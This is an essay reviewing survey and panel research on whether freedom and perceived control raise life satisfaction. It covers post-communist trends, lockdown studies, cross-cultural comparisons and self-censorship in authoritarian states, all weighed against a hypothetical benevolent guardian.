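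The transition looks much better twenty years after Easterlin's data end. According to Gallup, the median share of adults satisfied with their freedom across 29 formerly communist-ruled countries rose from 49% in 2009 to 69% in 2017 and 82% in 2025. No other region gained as much, and the seven largest national increases since 2006 were all in this region, led by Kosovo with 54 percentage points.

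Life evaluations rose too. Helliwell and colleagues report that most of the 21 countries that gained a point or more on the ladder between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025 are in Central and Eastern Europe. Czechia, at 6.82, is now level with the United States, and Lithuania, at 6.70, with the United Kingdom. The transition could look like a failure in a study that ended in 2005, but it would look like a major success in one that began in 2009.

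By contrast, satisfaction with freedom fell in established democracies, by 16 points in the United States, 15 in France, 13 in the United Kingdom and 10 in Canada. Life evaluation also fell significantly in 15 Western industrial countries and rose significantly in four.

The third column of the table shows how much these changes in freedom might affect satisfaction. Each figure is the change multiplied by 1.546, the coefficient from the regression by Helliwell and colleagues. This calculation assumes that the whole link between freedom and satisfaction is causal.

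| Country | Change in share satisfied with freedom, 2006–2025 | Ladder change that this would predict | Ladder score, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | +54 points | +0.83 | 6.91 |
| Albania | +42 points | +0.65 | 5.66 |
| Serbia | +38 points | +0.59 | 6.69 |
| France | −15 points | −0.23 | 6.59 |
| United States | −16 points | −0.25 | 6.82 |
| Lebanon | −18 points | −0.28 | 3.72 |
| Greece | −22 points | −0.34 | 5.70 |

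For the 29 countries as a group, a 33-point rise in freedom would predict a gain of about half a point in life satisfaction. That is a real improvement, but it would account for at most half of the gain in the countries that rose by a full point or more. Using the same study's other coefficient, which holds emotions constant, would halve the predicted gain.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the rise to political freedom. Most of the rise came long after the region's great expansion of liberties, and some of it came in places where that expansion had stopped or reversed. Poland had held free elections for two decades by 2009, when the regional median was at its lowest. Russia and Kyrgyzstan, which Gallup describes as more autocratic, are among the 29 countries where at least half of adults have been satisfied with their freedom since 2017.

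The timing of the decline fits economic conditions better than changes in the law. The low point of 2009 came just after the financial crisis, and the worldwide median had already dropped from 71% in 2006 to 65% in 2008. Laws on speech and voting did not change enough in those two years to explain the drop. Gallup also finds a strong link between satisfaction with freedom and people's feelings about their household finances. Where many people are satisfied with their freedom, few usually say that they find it difficult to live on their income. Greece and Lebanon, which both went through severe economic crises, had among the largest falls.

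Someone who can't afford to move out of a parent's flat may well tell Gallup that they are dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their life, even if no law stops them from moving. That answer is reasonable, because lack of money does restrict what people can do. So a guardian who made everyone rich could considerably raise reported satisfaction with freedom, and some of the observed rise may be due to people getting richer.

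Money explains the American decline less well, and that decline was concentrated among women and people under 50. Helliwell and colleagues find that life evaluations among people under 25 fell by an average of 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The fall in American satisfaction with freedom would predict a drop of only about a quarter of a point. Young people in these countries seem to have become less happy for several reasons, and feeling less free could be one of them or a result of being less happy.

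### Following the same people

Unlike national trends, panel surveys can show whether the people who came to feel freer were the ones who became more satisfied, because researchers interview the same people repeatedly. These surveys rarely measure freedom itself, but several measure perceived control.

*Locus of control and subjective well-being* (Kesavayuth, Tran and Zikos, 2022) analysed 41,696 observations of 17,428 Australians. Participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that they had little control over what happened to them or that they could do almost anything they set their minds to. A year later, they rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

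The researchers used a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with their own average, to test whether people were more satisfied than usual after feeling more in control than usual. A woman who is always cheerful and always feels in control does not affect the result. The model therefore removes the influence of stable temperament, which the comparisons between people in Verme's data could not do.

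An increase of one standard deviation in perceived control went with a rise of 0.111 standard deviations in life satisfaction a year later. If a standard deviation of life satisfaction is about 1.5 points, which is typical for such scales, the rise is about 0.17 points. Kesavayuth and colleagues call the effect quite large because it is about the same size as the effect of being unemployed in their data (0.115). Separation from a partner had an effect more than twice as large (0.285). The comparison with unemployment slightly overstates the importance of control, because a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person and the average, and most people's sense of control changes by less than that from one interview to the next.

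On the other hand, random error in the control scores probably makes the estimate too low. This error matters more in a fixed-effects model than in an ordinary comparison, because each person's score varies less over time than scores vary between people.

Measuring control a year before satisfaction reduces the risk that people feel in control merely because they are having a good day, but some troubles last for years. A long illness might make a man feel helpless in 2011 and dissatisfied in 2012, even if the helplessness did not cause the dissatisfaction. The researchers controlled for income, employment, marital status and negative life events, which should account for many such cases but not all.

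There is also good evidence that satisfaction affects control. *Mastering the canvas of life* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used three interviews, each four years apart, with 13,771 Americans over 50. Life satisfaction was one of 59 possible influences on control measured at the second interview. Among people who had the same sense of control, the same life satisfaction and similar personalities, health and wealth at the first interview, those who were one standard deviation more satisfied at the second scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on control at the third (plausible range 0.07 to 0.14).

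Positive emotions (0.15) and a sense of purpose (0.14) had even stronger links with later control, and hopelessness was linked to less control (-0.14). Better self-rated health was linked to more control and financial strain to less, but diagnoses such as cancer and stroke had no clear effect. A hidden factor could still have produced the link with life satisfaction. Kim and colleagues calculated that it would have to multiply the chances of both high satisfaction and high control by about 1.4, beyond the effects of everything they had already adjusted for.

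The two estimates, 0.111 in one direction and 0.10 in the other, come from different countries, age groups and intervals, so it is a coincidence that they are nearly equal. Still, they make it hard to believe that the link between control and satisfaction at a single point in time comes entirely from control making people satisfied. Some of it, perhaps a good deal, comes from satisfaction making people feel in control.

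Other factors that affect both perceived control and life satisfaction also add to the link between them. In a 25-year German panel, Infurna, Gerstorf and colleagues found that people with better self-rated health, more social activity and higher life satisfaction perceived more control. Older research suggested that major life events hardly change an adult's locus of control, which would limit how far a divorce or an illness could affect both control and satisfaction. Nguyen, Schurer and Mitrou dispute this in *The instability of locus of control*, using a longer panel and more flexible models. If events do change people's sense of control, researchers need data on those events to isolate the effect of control itself on satisfaction.

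*Perceived control in low-control circumstances*, also based on German panel data, examined people who lost their jobs. Life satisfaction fell more among those who had held stronger beliefs in their own control beforehand. Such beliefs seem to help until events contradict them, and then to make things worse. People who feel most in control might therefore suffer most under a new guardian, at least at first. However, losing a job also means losing income and status, and people with stronger control beliefs may have had better jobs to lose.

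### Sudden restrictions

In the spring of 2020, governments in many countries told people to stay at home. They did this because of the pandemic, not because people's satisfaction had changed, so reverse causation is not a serious worry in this case. It is much harder to separate the restrictions' effect on satisfaction from that of the virus.

Windsteiger, Ahlheim and Konrad (2021), in *Curtailment of Civil Liberties and Subjective Life Satisfaction*, surveyed about 4,000 Germans online between 10 and 20 April 2020, several weeks into the lockdown. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10, both currently and at the beginning of the year. Among those who received no special information, satisfaction fell by an average of 1.1 points.

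We can confidently attribute little of that figure to lost freedom, because people were also afraid of the virus, cut off from relatives and worried about money. In the same group, those who had lost their job or gone on short-time work reported an extra loss of 0.28 points, and the self-employed an extra 0.88.

To isolate the effect of the restrictions themselves, Windsteiger and colleagues used 14 questions to measure reactance, a person's general aversion to rules and restrictions that others impose. If losing freedom lowers satisfaction, people high in reactance should have lost more satisfaction. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to three groups. One received no information about how deadly the virus had been around Wuhan in China, another learned the average death rate there, and the third learned the death rate for each age group. Most people had greatly overestimated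 the danger, so the information usually made the virus seem less deadly and the lockdown harder to justify.

| Information received | Extra loss per standard deviation of reactance | Extra loss at the top compared with the bottom of the reactance scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Average death rate | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Death rate by age | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The last column compares people in the highest and lowest tenths of the scale, who are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Among people who still thought the virus was extremely deadly, those who hated restrictions lost hardly any more satisfaction than others did. Among those who had seen the death rates by age, the difference was about three-quarters of a point. In the group that saw only the average rate, reactance made a difference mainly among people who could recall roughly the right figure at the end of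 the survey.

These results suggest that people mind a restriction less when they believe there is a good reason for it, which fits the concept of autonomy in self-determination theory. People might therefore lose little satisfaction under a guardian whose reasons they accepted. But they could quickly become unhappy if they learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought. In this experiment, a few figures were enough to produce the effect.

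Windsteiger and colleagues randomly assigned only the information people received, not their reactance or their memories of January. They point out that their comparison is valid if everyone remembers January a little too fondly, because the bias is the same for all. It would not be valid if people who resent restrictions remember the time before them especially fondly. Random assignment still protects the difference between the information groups from this bias, unless the information itself changed how reactant people remembered January.

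People with an external locus of control also reported larger losses in this survey, which seems to contradict the finding about job loss. Timing may explain the difference. The job loss study used control beliefs measured before the event, while Windsteiger and colleagues measured them during the lockdown, when people whose lives had been badly disrupted had good reason to feel they had little control. Alternatively, believing that one is in control may help people cope with a shared setback but make a personal one harder.

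*How Trust Makes a Difference* (Bittmann, 2021) avoids the problem of memory by using panel data from Germans who rated their satisfaction both before and during the pandemic. Their satisfaction did fall sharply, and it fell more among people who had little trust in the government, the courts or the media before the crisis. These people were probably less ready to believe that the restrictions were necessary, which agrees with the experiment, but they may also have had worse jobs or smaller homes.

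Being less satisfied with life did not necessarily turn people against those who restricted them. *Restrictions to Civil Liberties in a Pandemic and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Graeber, Meister and Poutvaara, 2023) compared how opinion changed in German states with and without stay-at-home orders at the start of the pandemic. The orders notably increased satisfaction with democracy and moved political support towards centrist parties. Many people seem to have approved of losing a freedom that they missed. But they expected to get it back, and the governments that took it away would have to face them at the next election, neither of which a permanent guardian could promise.

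Freedom appears to matter more to some people's life satisfaction than to others'. Konrad and Simon (2021), in *Paternalism Attitudes and the Happiness Value of Fundamental Freedoms*, measured how far people want the state to stop them from harming themselves, and found wide disagreement. In their pandemic survey, those who preferred to choose for themselves, even at the risk of self-harm, got more life satisfaction from personal freedoms. Under a guardian, these people might lose far more satisfaction than others.

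## How wealth and culture change the importance of autonomy

Freedom may also matter more in some societies than in others. A guardian that met everyone's material needs would govern a rich population, so we need to know whether the link between freedom and satisfaction weakens or strengthens as countries get richer.

People who expect guardianship to be bearable should predict that autonomy matters less in richer societies. If powerlessness hurts mainly because it brings hunger and insecurity, it should hurt less in Norway than in Nigeria. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart predicted the reverse. He thought that a little extra income makes a large difference to people who lack food and shelter, but that the non-economic parts of life become more important once they have these things (Fischer and Boer, 2011, *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*). According to Waterschoot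 and Ryan's summary of his theory, Christian Welzel argues that people seek freedom when they have the means to use it.

### How an interaction works

Both predictions are about an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Average life satisfaction | People who answer 4 on freedom | People who answer 8 on freedom | Difference |
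|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Rich country | 6.0 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

If wealth is 0 in the poor country and 1 in the rich one, this equation produces all four averages:

*satisfaction = 4.2 + 0.2 × freedom + 0.2 × wealth + 0.2 × (freedom × wealth)*

In the poor country the last two terms are zero, and each step of freedom adds 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 in the rich country. If the coefficient of the last term, called the interaction, were negative, freedom would matter less in the rich country, as defenders of guardianship expect.

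A positive interaction would not settle the dispute, though, because freedom can matter more in rich countries even if poor people would gain by giving it up for wealth. In this example, rich people who feel rather unfree (6.0) are slightly more satisfied than poor people who feel free (5.8). A poor villager who gave up freedom for wealth would gain 0.2 points, while someone who was already rich and gave up the same amount of freedom would lose 1.6.

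### Sixty-six countries

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, worked with Mohsen Joshanloo and Kuba Krys to look for this interaction. According to Aalto University's *Having autonomy in your life is more important in wealthier countries* (2026), they used World Values Survey interviews with nearly 100,000 people in 66 countries between 2017 and 2023. They compared how much freedom and control people said they had with how happy and satisfied with their lives they said they were, and checked whether the link depended on a country's income per person.

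Particle.news' *Global Study Finds Autonomy Tied to Happiness Worldwide* reports a link between felt freedom and happiness almost everywhere, and a stronger link in richer countries. National wealth accounted for about a third of the differences between countries in the strength of this link, which corresponds to a correlation of about .58 between wealth and strength. Wealth is therefore a fair guide to how much felt freedom matters in a country, but two-thirds of the differences have other sources, including chance.

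There were a few exceptions. Particle.news lists Nigeria and Lebanon, where freedom had no significant link with happiness, and Iraq, where it had none with life satisfaction. The average national sample was about 1,500 people, large enough that even a correlation of .06 would normally be significant, so these links were probably very weak. All three countries have had serious violence in recent decades, which fits the idea that safety comes first. But this is weak evidence, because 66 countries and two outcomes gave 132 chances to find an exception, and it is easy to find something that any three countries have in common.

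Martela advises governments to raise incomes if the country is very poor, and to pay more attention to autonomy as it gets richer. A guardian that followed this advice would have to hand decisions back to people as it made them richer.

Measurement error could also explain part of the result. Random error in the answers about freedom makes the link look weaker than it is, and there may be more of it in poor countries, where fewer people are used to rating abstractions from 1 to 10. If 70% of the variation in those answers were genuine in rich countries but only 50% in poor ones, the same real effect would look 1.4 times as large in the rich countries. These percentages are guesses, but a moderate difference in the quality of answers could produce a good part of the pattern.

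Freedom may also correlate less with life satisfaction in poor countries because money matters more there, even if each step of freedom adds just as much satisfaction as it does elsewhere. *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction* (Oishi, Diener and colleagues, 1999) analysed answers from 54,446 people in 39 nations and found that satisfaction with one's finances was more strongly associated with life satisfaction in poorer nations. Where money determines whether people eat, it causes much of the variation in life satisfaction, so freedom can account for only a smaller share.

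None of these explanations helps the defenders of guardianship much. Their case requires the link to weaken as people get richer, and the 66 countries show no sign of that.

### Wealth or individualism

Martela and his colleagues also found a stronger link in individualistic countries, but rich countries tend to be individualistic, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or individualism is responsible. According to Fischer and Boer, the two share up to about half of their variation across the countries studied, a correlation of up to about .7. That much overlap makes the margins of error for their separate effects about 1.4 times as wide, so 66 countries give only about as much precision as 33 would without the overlap.

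To separate the effects of wealth and individualism, researchers need countries that are rich but not individualistic, or individualistic but poor. Fischer and Boer point to several East Asian countries that are more collectivist than their wealth would predict. But these countries are few and neighbouring, and they share much of their history and their habits of answering surveys, so they make a weak test.

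The measure of individualism adds to the difficulty. Martela and his colleagues used the Global Collectivism Index, which is based on behaviour such as sharing a household or transport. Martela considers it imperfect but prefers it to older measures, some of which include things like good physical working conditions that have nothing obvious to do with collectivism. A family of seven may share a flat because they like living together or because they can't afford two. If some families share for the second reason, the index partly measures poverty, and some of its overlap with wealth comes from how it is constructed.

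If wealth itself makes freedom matter more, a guardian who enriched a collectivist society would also make its people more sensitive to a lack of freedom. If individualism is responsible, people in that society could become rich and stay fairly content with having decisions made for them, as long as their culture did not change. But culture often changes as countries get richer, and a powerful guardian might be able to influence how.

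### Societies with individualist values

Fischer and Boer asked whether wealth or individualism better predicts how well people feel. They combined published studies of 420,599 people in 63 societies, covering nearly forty years. The studies measured distress rather than life satisfaction, using three clinical questionnaires on general psychological health, anxiety and exhaustion from work. Critics had complained that questions about happiness favour Western cultures, where people are expected to be cheerful, and the researchers hoped that questions about lost sleep or constant tension would be fairer.

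Individualism predicted distress better than wealth did on every measure, and wealth was no longer a significant predictor once individualism was included. The General Health Questionnaire runs from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.169. A country one unit higher in individualism (about one standard deviation) scored 0.029 lower, or about a sixth of the average. Fischer and Boer conclude that money reduces distress mainly by giving people more autonomy.

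That conclusion goes further than the data. Nobody in these studies reported how free they felt. The individualism score describes a whole country, and Fischer and Boer built it from three sets of ratings of cultural values, by Inglehart, Geert Hofstede and Shalom Schwartz. A country can value independence highly while many of its people feel trapped. Inglehart's rating, in its usual form, also includes a question about how happy people are, so the score partly overlaps with what it is supposed to predict. The samples were also uneven, with many nurses and teachers answering the questions on exhaustion and many students answering those on anxiety.

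The relationship between individualism and distress wasn't a straight line. Among the more traditional societies, greater individualism went with more distress on the general health questionnaire. Nigerian samples averaged 0.11, healthier than the American average of 0.20. Among the more individualistic European societies, distress fell as individualism rose, but the improvement levelled off at the high end. Anxiety at a given moment rose slightly in the most individualistic countries. The questionnaires on lasting anxiety and exhaustion showed no reliable curve of this kind, so the evidence that a culture can be too individualistic is at most suggestive.

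Fischer and Boer also found an interaction between wealth and individualism, but in the opposite direction to Martela's. Greater individualism was associated with much lower distress in poor countries but only slightly lower distress in rich ones. For general health and exhaustion, the interaction appeared only after they had allowed for curves in the other relationships, and they advise caution in interpreting it.

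The two results can both be true. Martela and his colleagues tested whether, within a country, the people who feel free also feel good, while Fischer and Boer compared whole countries. In a rich country where nearly everyone has plenty of freedom, a more individualistic culture might add little to average well-being, even if the few people who feel unfree are miserable. Neither result is much of a guide to life under a guardian, because taking away people's decisions is different from making their culture less individualistic. People could keep their individualist values but lose their decision rights, which might be worse than losing both.

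### Whether autonomy is a Western need

Self-determination theory holds that everyone needs autonomy, whatever their culture, but that what supports autonomy can differ from one school or culture to another. *Variations in need supports in education* (2025), a review by Richard Ryan and colleagues, sums up this position as "universality without uniformity".

The psychologists Hazel Markus and Barry Schwartz argue that educated Westerners value choice as a way to express who they are, and mistakenly assume that this is human nature. They say people elsewhere define themselves more through their relationships and obligations, and may not experience a choice as an opportunity at all. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, white American children were most motivated when they picked their own task, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers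 had picked it.

Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), in *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth*, describe four positions in this dispute. Each makes a different prediction about how closely autonomy and wellbeing go together:

| Position | Expected link |
|---|---|
| Strict universalism | Equally strong in every culture |
| Compensation | Present everywhere, but stronger where autonomy is scarce |
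| Cultural matching | Present everywhere, but stronger where the culture prizes autonomy |
| Strict relativism | Present only where the culture prizes autonomy |

Martela said his study shows that both sides are right, which here means cultural matching. Oishi and colleagues found the same pattern across 39 nations. Satisfaction with freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualistic nations.

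However, studies using psychologists' own scales of autonomy show a similar correlation between autonomy and wellbeing in the United States and East Asia. *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2018) combined 22 samples from the United States and 14 from East Asia, with a total of 12,906 people. The average correlation was .46, and the difference of .05 between the two regions was not statistically significant. This supports universalism, although 36 samples can't rule out a modest difference.

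Vite and colleagues studied schoolchildren from kindergarten to the end of secondary school, using 90 reports from many countries. The average correlation was .37. It was stronger in East Asia (.45) than in the United States and Canada (.27), and stronger in countries that score low on Hofstede's 100-point index of individualism. The correlation would differ by about .14 between two countries 70 points apart on the index. Vite and colleagues consider this evidence for compensation. A Korean teenager who seldom gets to decide anything may enjoy the occasional chance more than a Canadian who often does.

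Vite and colleagues' results for depression, anxiety and other distress point the other way. Autonomy was more closely tied to low distress in the United States and Canada (−.40) than in East Asia (−.26), which looks like cultural matching, though the North American figure comes from only seven studies. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, in which case all these correlations are somewhat too high. One study they cite found no significant link between autonomy and depressive symptoms among Chinese children, whose symptoms did depend on feeling competent and close to others. Strict relativists could cite that study, but few others in the collection would support their view.

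The surveys and the meta-analyses may disagree because they measured different things. The surveys measured choice and control, which critics expect to matter most in the West. Psychologists' scales are supposed to measure whether people endorse what they do, which should matter everywhere according to the theory. If both expectations are right, the link found in the surveys should vary more with culture than the link found in the meta-analyses. Yu's result fits this explanation well, but Vite's fits it only partly. The explanation is also somewhat doubtful because the standard scales include items about choice and freedom too. Vite and colleagues wanted to compare definitions of autonomy directly, but couldn't because the studies they found defined it too similarly.

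Both kinds of evidence count against strict relativism. People who feel freer are more satisfied with their lives in nearly all of the 66 countries, and autonomy is linked to wellbeing at least as strongly in East Asia as in North America. *Beyond God and government* (2020) found a positive link between personal control and wellbeing at every level of national income. A guardian therefore could not assume that people in a collectivist society would be indifferent to autonomy, though whether it would have to deprive them of autonomy is a separate question.

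### Choosing to be guided

In self-determination theory, a nun who has willingly vowed obedience still counts as autonomous. The theory's defenders say that critics such as Markus confuse autonomy in this sense with independence, which may be a Western preference.

Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between autonomy and independence. In *Cooperative environments bolster feelings of autonomy in dyads, teams, and organizations*, researchers varied how the payoffs in a decision task depended on other people. Participants felt more autonomous when they had to cooperate than when they competed or when their results did not depend on anyone else. If autonomy were simply independence, it should have been highest when results did not depend on anyone else.

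Children offer a closer comparison with guardianship, because their parents have the final say over much of their lives. *Disentangling autonomy-supportive and psychologically controlling parenting* (2024) combined studies from many cultures, covering 126,423 people. Children whose parents supported their autonomy had higher wellbeing, with an average correlation of .30. Supportive parents still set bedtimes, but they typically explain them and listen to objections. Easy-going children may also make it easier for parents to be supportive, so part of the correlation may reflect the child's effect on the parent.

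If the theory is right, a guardian whom people endorsed would not frustrate their need for autonomy. This seriously weakens the argument that guardianship must make people unhappy because humans need autonomy. Anyone making that argument would then also have to assume that people would not endorse guardianship, or would not keep endorsing it.

A nun can leave the convent, though she may have to give up a lot, but people who stopped endorsing rule by a guardian with the final say over everyone would have no way to leave. In a large population, some people would surely stop endorsing it, and the German lockdown experiment suggests that a few new facts could be enough to change their minds.

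People who don't value autonomy may still be worse off without it. Vite and colleagues describe a study by Chen and others of young people in the United States, Belgium, China and Peru, in which autonomy was related to wellbeing regardless of how much participants valued or wanted it. This fits poorly with Konrad and Simon's finding that people who prefer to choose for themselves get more satisfaction from personal freedoms. The two studies measured different things, and perhaps people vary in how much they like having options but all dislike being coerced. If so, a guardian could safely make many decisions for people who did not want to make them, as long as it did not coerce them.

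The theory also has trouble with people who endorse a guardian's rule because the guardian raised them to. They would probably score high on a scale of autonomy, since it measures only how they feel about what they do. Critics could reasonably deny that such people had chosen anything, but neither the scores nor the theory's predictions about wellbeing would support that objection.

Autonomy is also only one of the theory's three needs. Another is competence, and even people who fully approved of a guardian might have little to be good at if it did everything important better than they could.

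### Rich countries are also free countries

Nearly all the evidence on rich people comes from countries where they can vote, change jobs and sue the government. A few rich states have little political freedom, but there are too few to show how wealth without freedom would affect people in general. Waterschoot and Ryan admit that their data can't fully separate democracy from economic development either.

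The strong link Martela found between perceived freedom and life satisfaction in rich countries may exaggerate what people would lose under a guardian. A Dane who answers 2 on the freedom question lives in a country that restricts her very little, so she probably feels unfree for a personal reason, such as chronic pain, heavy debt or a controlling husband. Any of these would make her miserable anyway. Her low satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of how she would feel if she were healthy and out of debt and a wise guardian made her decisions.

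Every Dane in the survey still has the right to decide how to live. Even a woman with a controlling husband can divorce him, and knowing this may make her situation easier to bear. The right to leave may matter as much as how free people feel from day to day, but a comparison among people who all have that right cannot show how much it matters.

The data also cover a limited range of conditions. King, Haw and Wang (2024) complain that much of the research on support for psychological needs in teaching comes from a small group of societies, mostly Western, educated, rich and democratic. The 66 countries are a much broader sample, but even the richest has sick people without a cure and workers who can't afford to quit. If a guardian ended scarcity, freedom might become even more important, because people would have the means to do almost anything they chose. It might also become less important,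 because people would no longer need it for much of what they use it for now, such as escaping a bad job or a bad landlord.

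## Why people feel free under governments that restrict freedom

In a few countries, people have little political freedom but report plenty of personal freedom. In 2025, more than 90% of adults in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain told Gallup they were satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, although all four countries have very low ratings for political freedom. In Greece, which has a high rating, only 48% were satisfied.

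Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points out of 100, including 5 of 40 for political rights and 13 of 60 for civil liberties. Seven hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority, and the law bans political parties. According to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026), the United States and South Africa both scored 81, the lowest US score since the 100-point scale began in 2002.

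Life evaluations don't follow these scores closely. Helliwell and colleagues report averages for 2023–2025 of 6.821 in the Emirates, 6.817 in Saudi Arabia, 6.816 in the United States and 6.585 in Singapore, where one party has governed since independence. The differences among the first three are far too small to be meaningful, despite a gap of 63 points in political freedom between the Emirates and the United States. South Africa has the same freedom score as the United States but averaged 5.009, 1.8 rungs lower on the ladder.

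| Country | Satisfied with their freedom, 2025 | Life evaluation, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | over 90% | 6.82 |
| Vietnam | over 90% | 6.43 |
| Bahrain | over 90% | 6.25 |
| Cambodia | over 90% | 4.46 |
| United States | about 75% | 6.82 |
| Greece | 48% | 5.70 |

People in countries with more political freedom tend to be more satisfied with their personal freedom, but the link is loose. In some countries, people say they are satisfied even though their rulers have the final say over public life, as a guardian would. If they mean it, people might also be content under a guardian, but they may only be afraid to complain.

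### Daily life and politics

People who hear Gallup's question may think about their jobs, evenings and families before they think about parliament. Freedom House mostly rates other things. Only four of the 25 questions in its score, each worth up to four points, cover personal autonomy, which includes changing jobs, starting a business and choosing a spouse. A government could lose most of the other 84 points for how it handles elections, courts, newspapers and unions, and still leave people free in nearly everything Gallup's question brings to mind.

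This does not neatly explain the Emirates, because Freedom House gives the country one point out of four on each of those four questions. By that assessment, the restrictions reach well into daily life. They probably affect particular groups most, such as labourers whose right to stay depends on their employer, while an Emirati man from a prosperous family may rarely notice them.

People may also care about some political liberties more than others. Waterschoot and Ryan asked 535 Americans how well various democratic principles worked in the United States. Those who thought that the country protected human rights, or that its elections were free and fair, felt more autonomous and were more satisfied with their lives. Perceived freedom of speech was not independently related to either. If this is true elsewhere, censorship might have little effect on how free people feel from day to day, but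 Americans have too little experience of censorship to judge this well.

### Citizens and migrants

Most residents of the Emirates are foreigners, and Gallup interviews residents, so the national figures mainly reflect migrants' answers. In 2013–2015, Emirati citizens averaged 7.06 on the ladder and other residents 6.48. The overall average was 6.57, so citizens must have been only about 16% of the weighted sample.

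The UAE government's publicity page *World Happiness Report-2024* gives similar results for later years. It ranks Emiratis alone 12th in the world in 2017, when the whole country ranked 21st, and 11th in 2018, when the country ranked 20th.

Citizens of the other Gulf monarchies also rate their lives fairly highly. Crabtree, in *High Life Ratings Set GCC States Apart in Arab World*, describes 2009 and 2010 surveys of Bahraini, Kuwaiti, Qatari, Saudi and Emirati citizens. Gallup counts people as "thriving" if they put their present life on rung 7 or higher and expect to reach at least rung 8. In the median Gulf country 44% of citizens were thriving, close to the median of 43% across 35 high-income countries.

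These results don't cover satisfaction with freedom. But if citizens are still about 16% of the Emirates' sample, their satisfaction alone can't explain a total above 90%. Even if every citizen was satisfied with their freedom, at least 88% of the migrants must have been satisfied too.

Migrants' answers are limited evidence about a guardian that governed everyone, though, because migrants are a self-selected group. They chose to move to the Emirates, usually for money, and many of those who hated it will have gone home before a pollster could reach them. The poorest may also be missing, because Gallup held the 2013–2015 interviews by telephone in Arabic and English, which left out labourers who spoke neither.

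A World Happiness Report on migration found that immigrants' happiness depends largely on how happy the locals are and how happy people are in the immigrants' home country. So a worker from a poorer, less happy country would tend to be less happy than Emiratis, as the averages suggest, whether or not he minded having no vote.

### Money

Worldwide, satisfaction with freedom is linked to household finances, which suggests that financially comfortable people feel free because they can afford to do what they like. Bahrain and the Emirates allow a rough test, because both are monarchies with few political rights, but Emirati citizens felt much better off. In the surveys that Crabtree describes, 50% of Emiratis said they were living comfortably on their income, compared with 19% of Bahrainis. Gallup classified 63% of Emiratis and 27% of Bahrainis as thriving.

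Early in 2011, tens of thousands of Bahrainis protested against their government, while the richer Emirates stayed largely quiet. This fits the idea that people put up with having no say as long as they live well. But Bahrain also differed from the Emirates in that most of its citizens are Shia Muslims ruled by a Sunni family, and many Shia complained of discrimination.

Cambodia is harder to explain by wealth. Its people are poor and rate their lives more than a rung lower than Greeks do, yet the share satisfied with their freedom is nearly twice as large as in Greece. Wealth may help people feel free, but it evidently isn't necessary.

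### Expectations

People may judge their freedom against what they are used to. Many older Cambodians and Vietnamese remember war, hunger and much tighter control over where they could live and work. Greeks remember the years before the debt crisis, when a young person with a degree could expect a job and a flat. A Cambodian with a motorbike and a market stall might feel freer than a Greek graduate living with her parents, even though the Cambodian has fewer rights.

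Waterschoot and Ryan suggest that something similar happens with democracy. In countries where people have long taken their liberties for granted, legislative gridlock or growing polarization may make them much less satisfied with how democracy works. In countries where democracy is newer, a small improvement may feel like a real gain in voice. Gallup's trends since 2006 fit this, with falls in several old democracies and large gains in formerly communist countries.

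However, the surveys don't record what people compare their freedom with, so nobody can check this explanation directly. Changes in living standards could produce much of the same pattern. If expectations do matter a great deal, people who had never governed themselves would find a guardian easier to accept than people used to elections, who would start with expectations like those of Greeks.

### Whether people say what they think

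People who live under a repressive government may also tell an interviewer whatever seems safe. Residents of the United Arab Emirates have reason to be careful. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents in 2025. According to the internet edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, ordinary users face surveillance and arrest for peaceful activity online. If a stranger calls and asks someone there whether she is satisfied with her freedom, she might reasonably say yes even if she isn't.

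Political scientists measure this kind of caution with list experiments. They give half the participants a list of, for example, three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government". Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but if the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive one. Comparing that figure with the answers to a direct question shows how many people are hiding their opinion.

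Most of this research is about China. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments, which they consider an upper bound on actual support. In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) found a smaller gap of 16 to 22 percentage points, and wealthy, urban, female and younger people concealed their views most. When Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia, support for Vladimir Putin fell only from 87% to about 80%.

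If citizens were afraid to judge their government, more of them should refuse to answer or say "don't know" when a survey asks about it. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) reports that people in many authoritarian countries skip such questions no more often than people in democracies do. But self-censorship was higher in countries where no one can compete for the top office in an election. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam are all such countries, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

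These studies measured support for governments and parties. Gallup's question about freedom is less dangerous to answer honestly, because people can be dissatisfied with their freedom for reasons unrelated to the government, such as work or family. If we nevertheless applied the corrections from China to the Emirates' 90%, it would fall to 68% using Robinson and Tannenberg's largest gap, and to 50% using Carter and colleagues'. Even 50% would be slightly above the Greek figure, though far below the world median of 82%. Fear could therefore explain why the scores are unusually high, but probably not all of the satisfaction people report.

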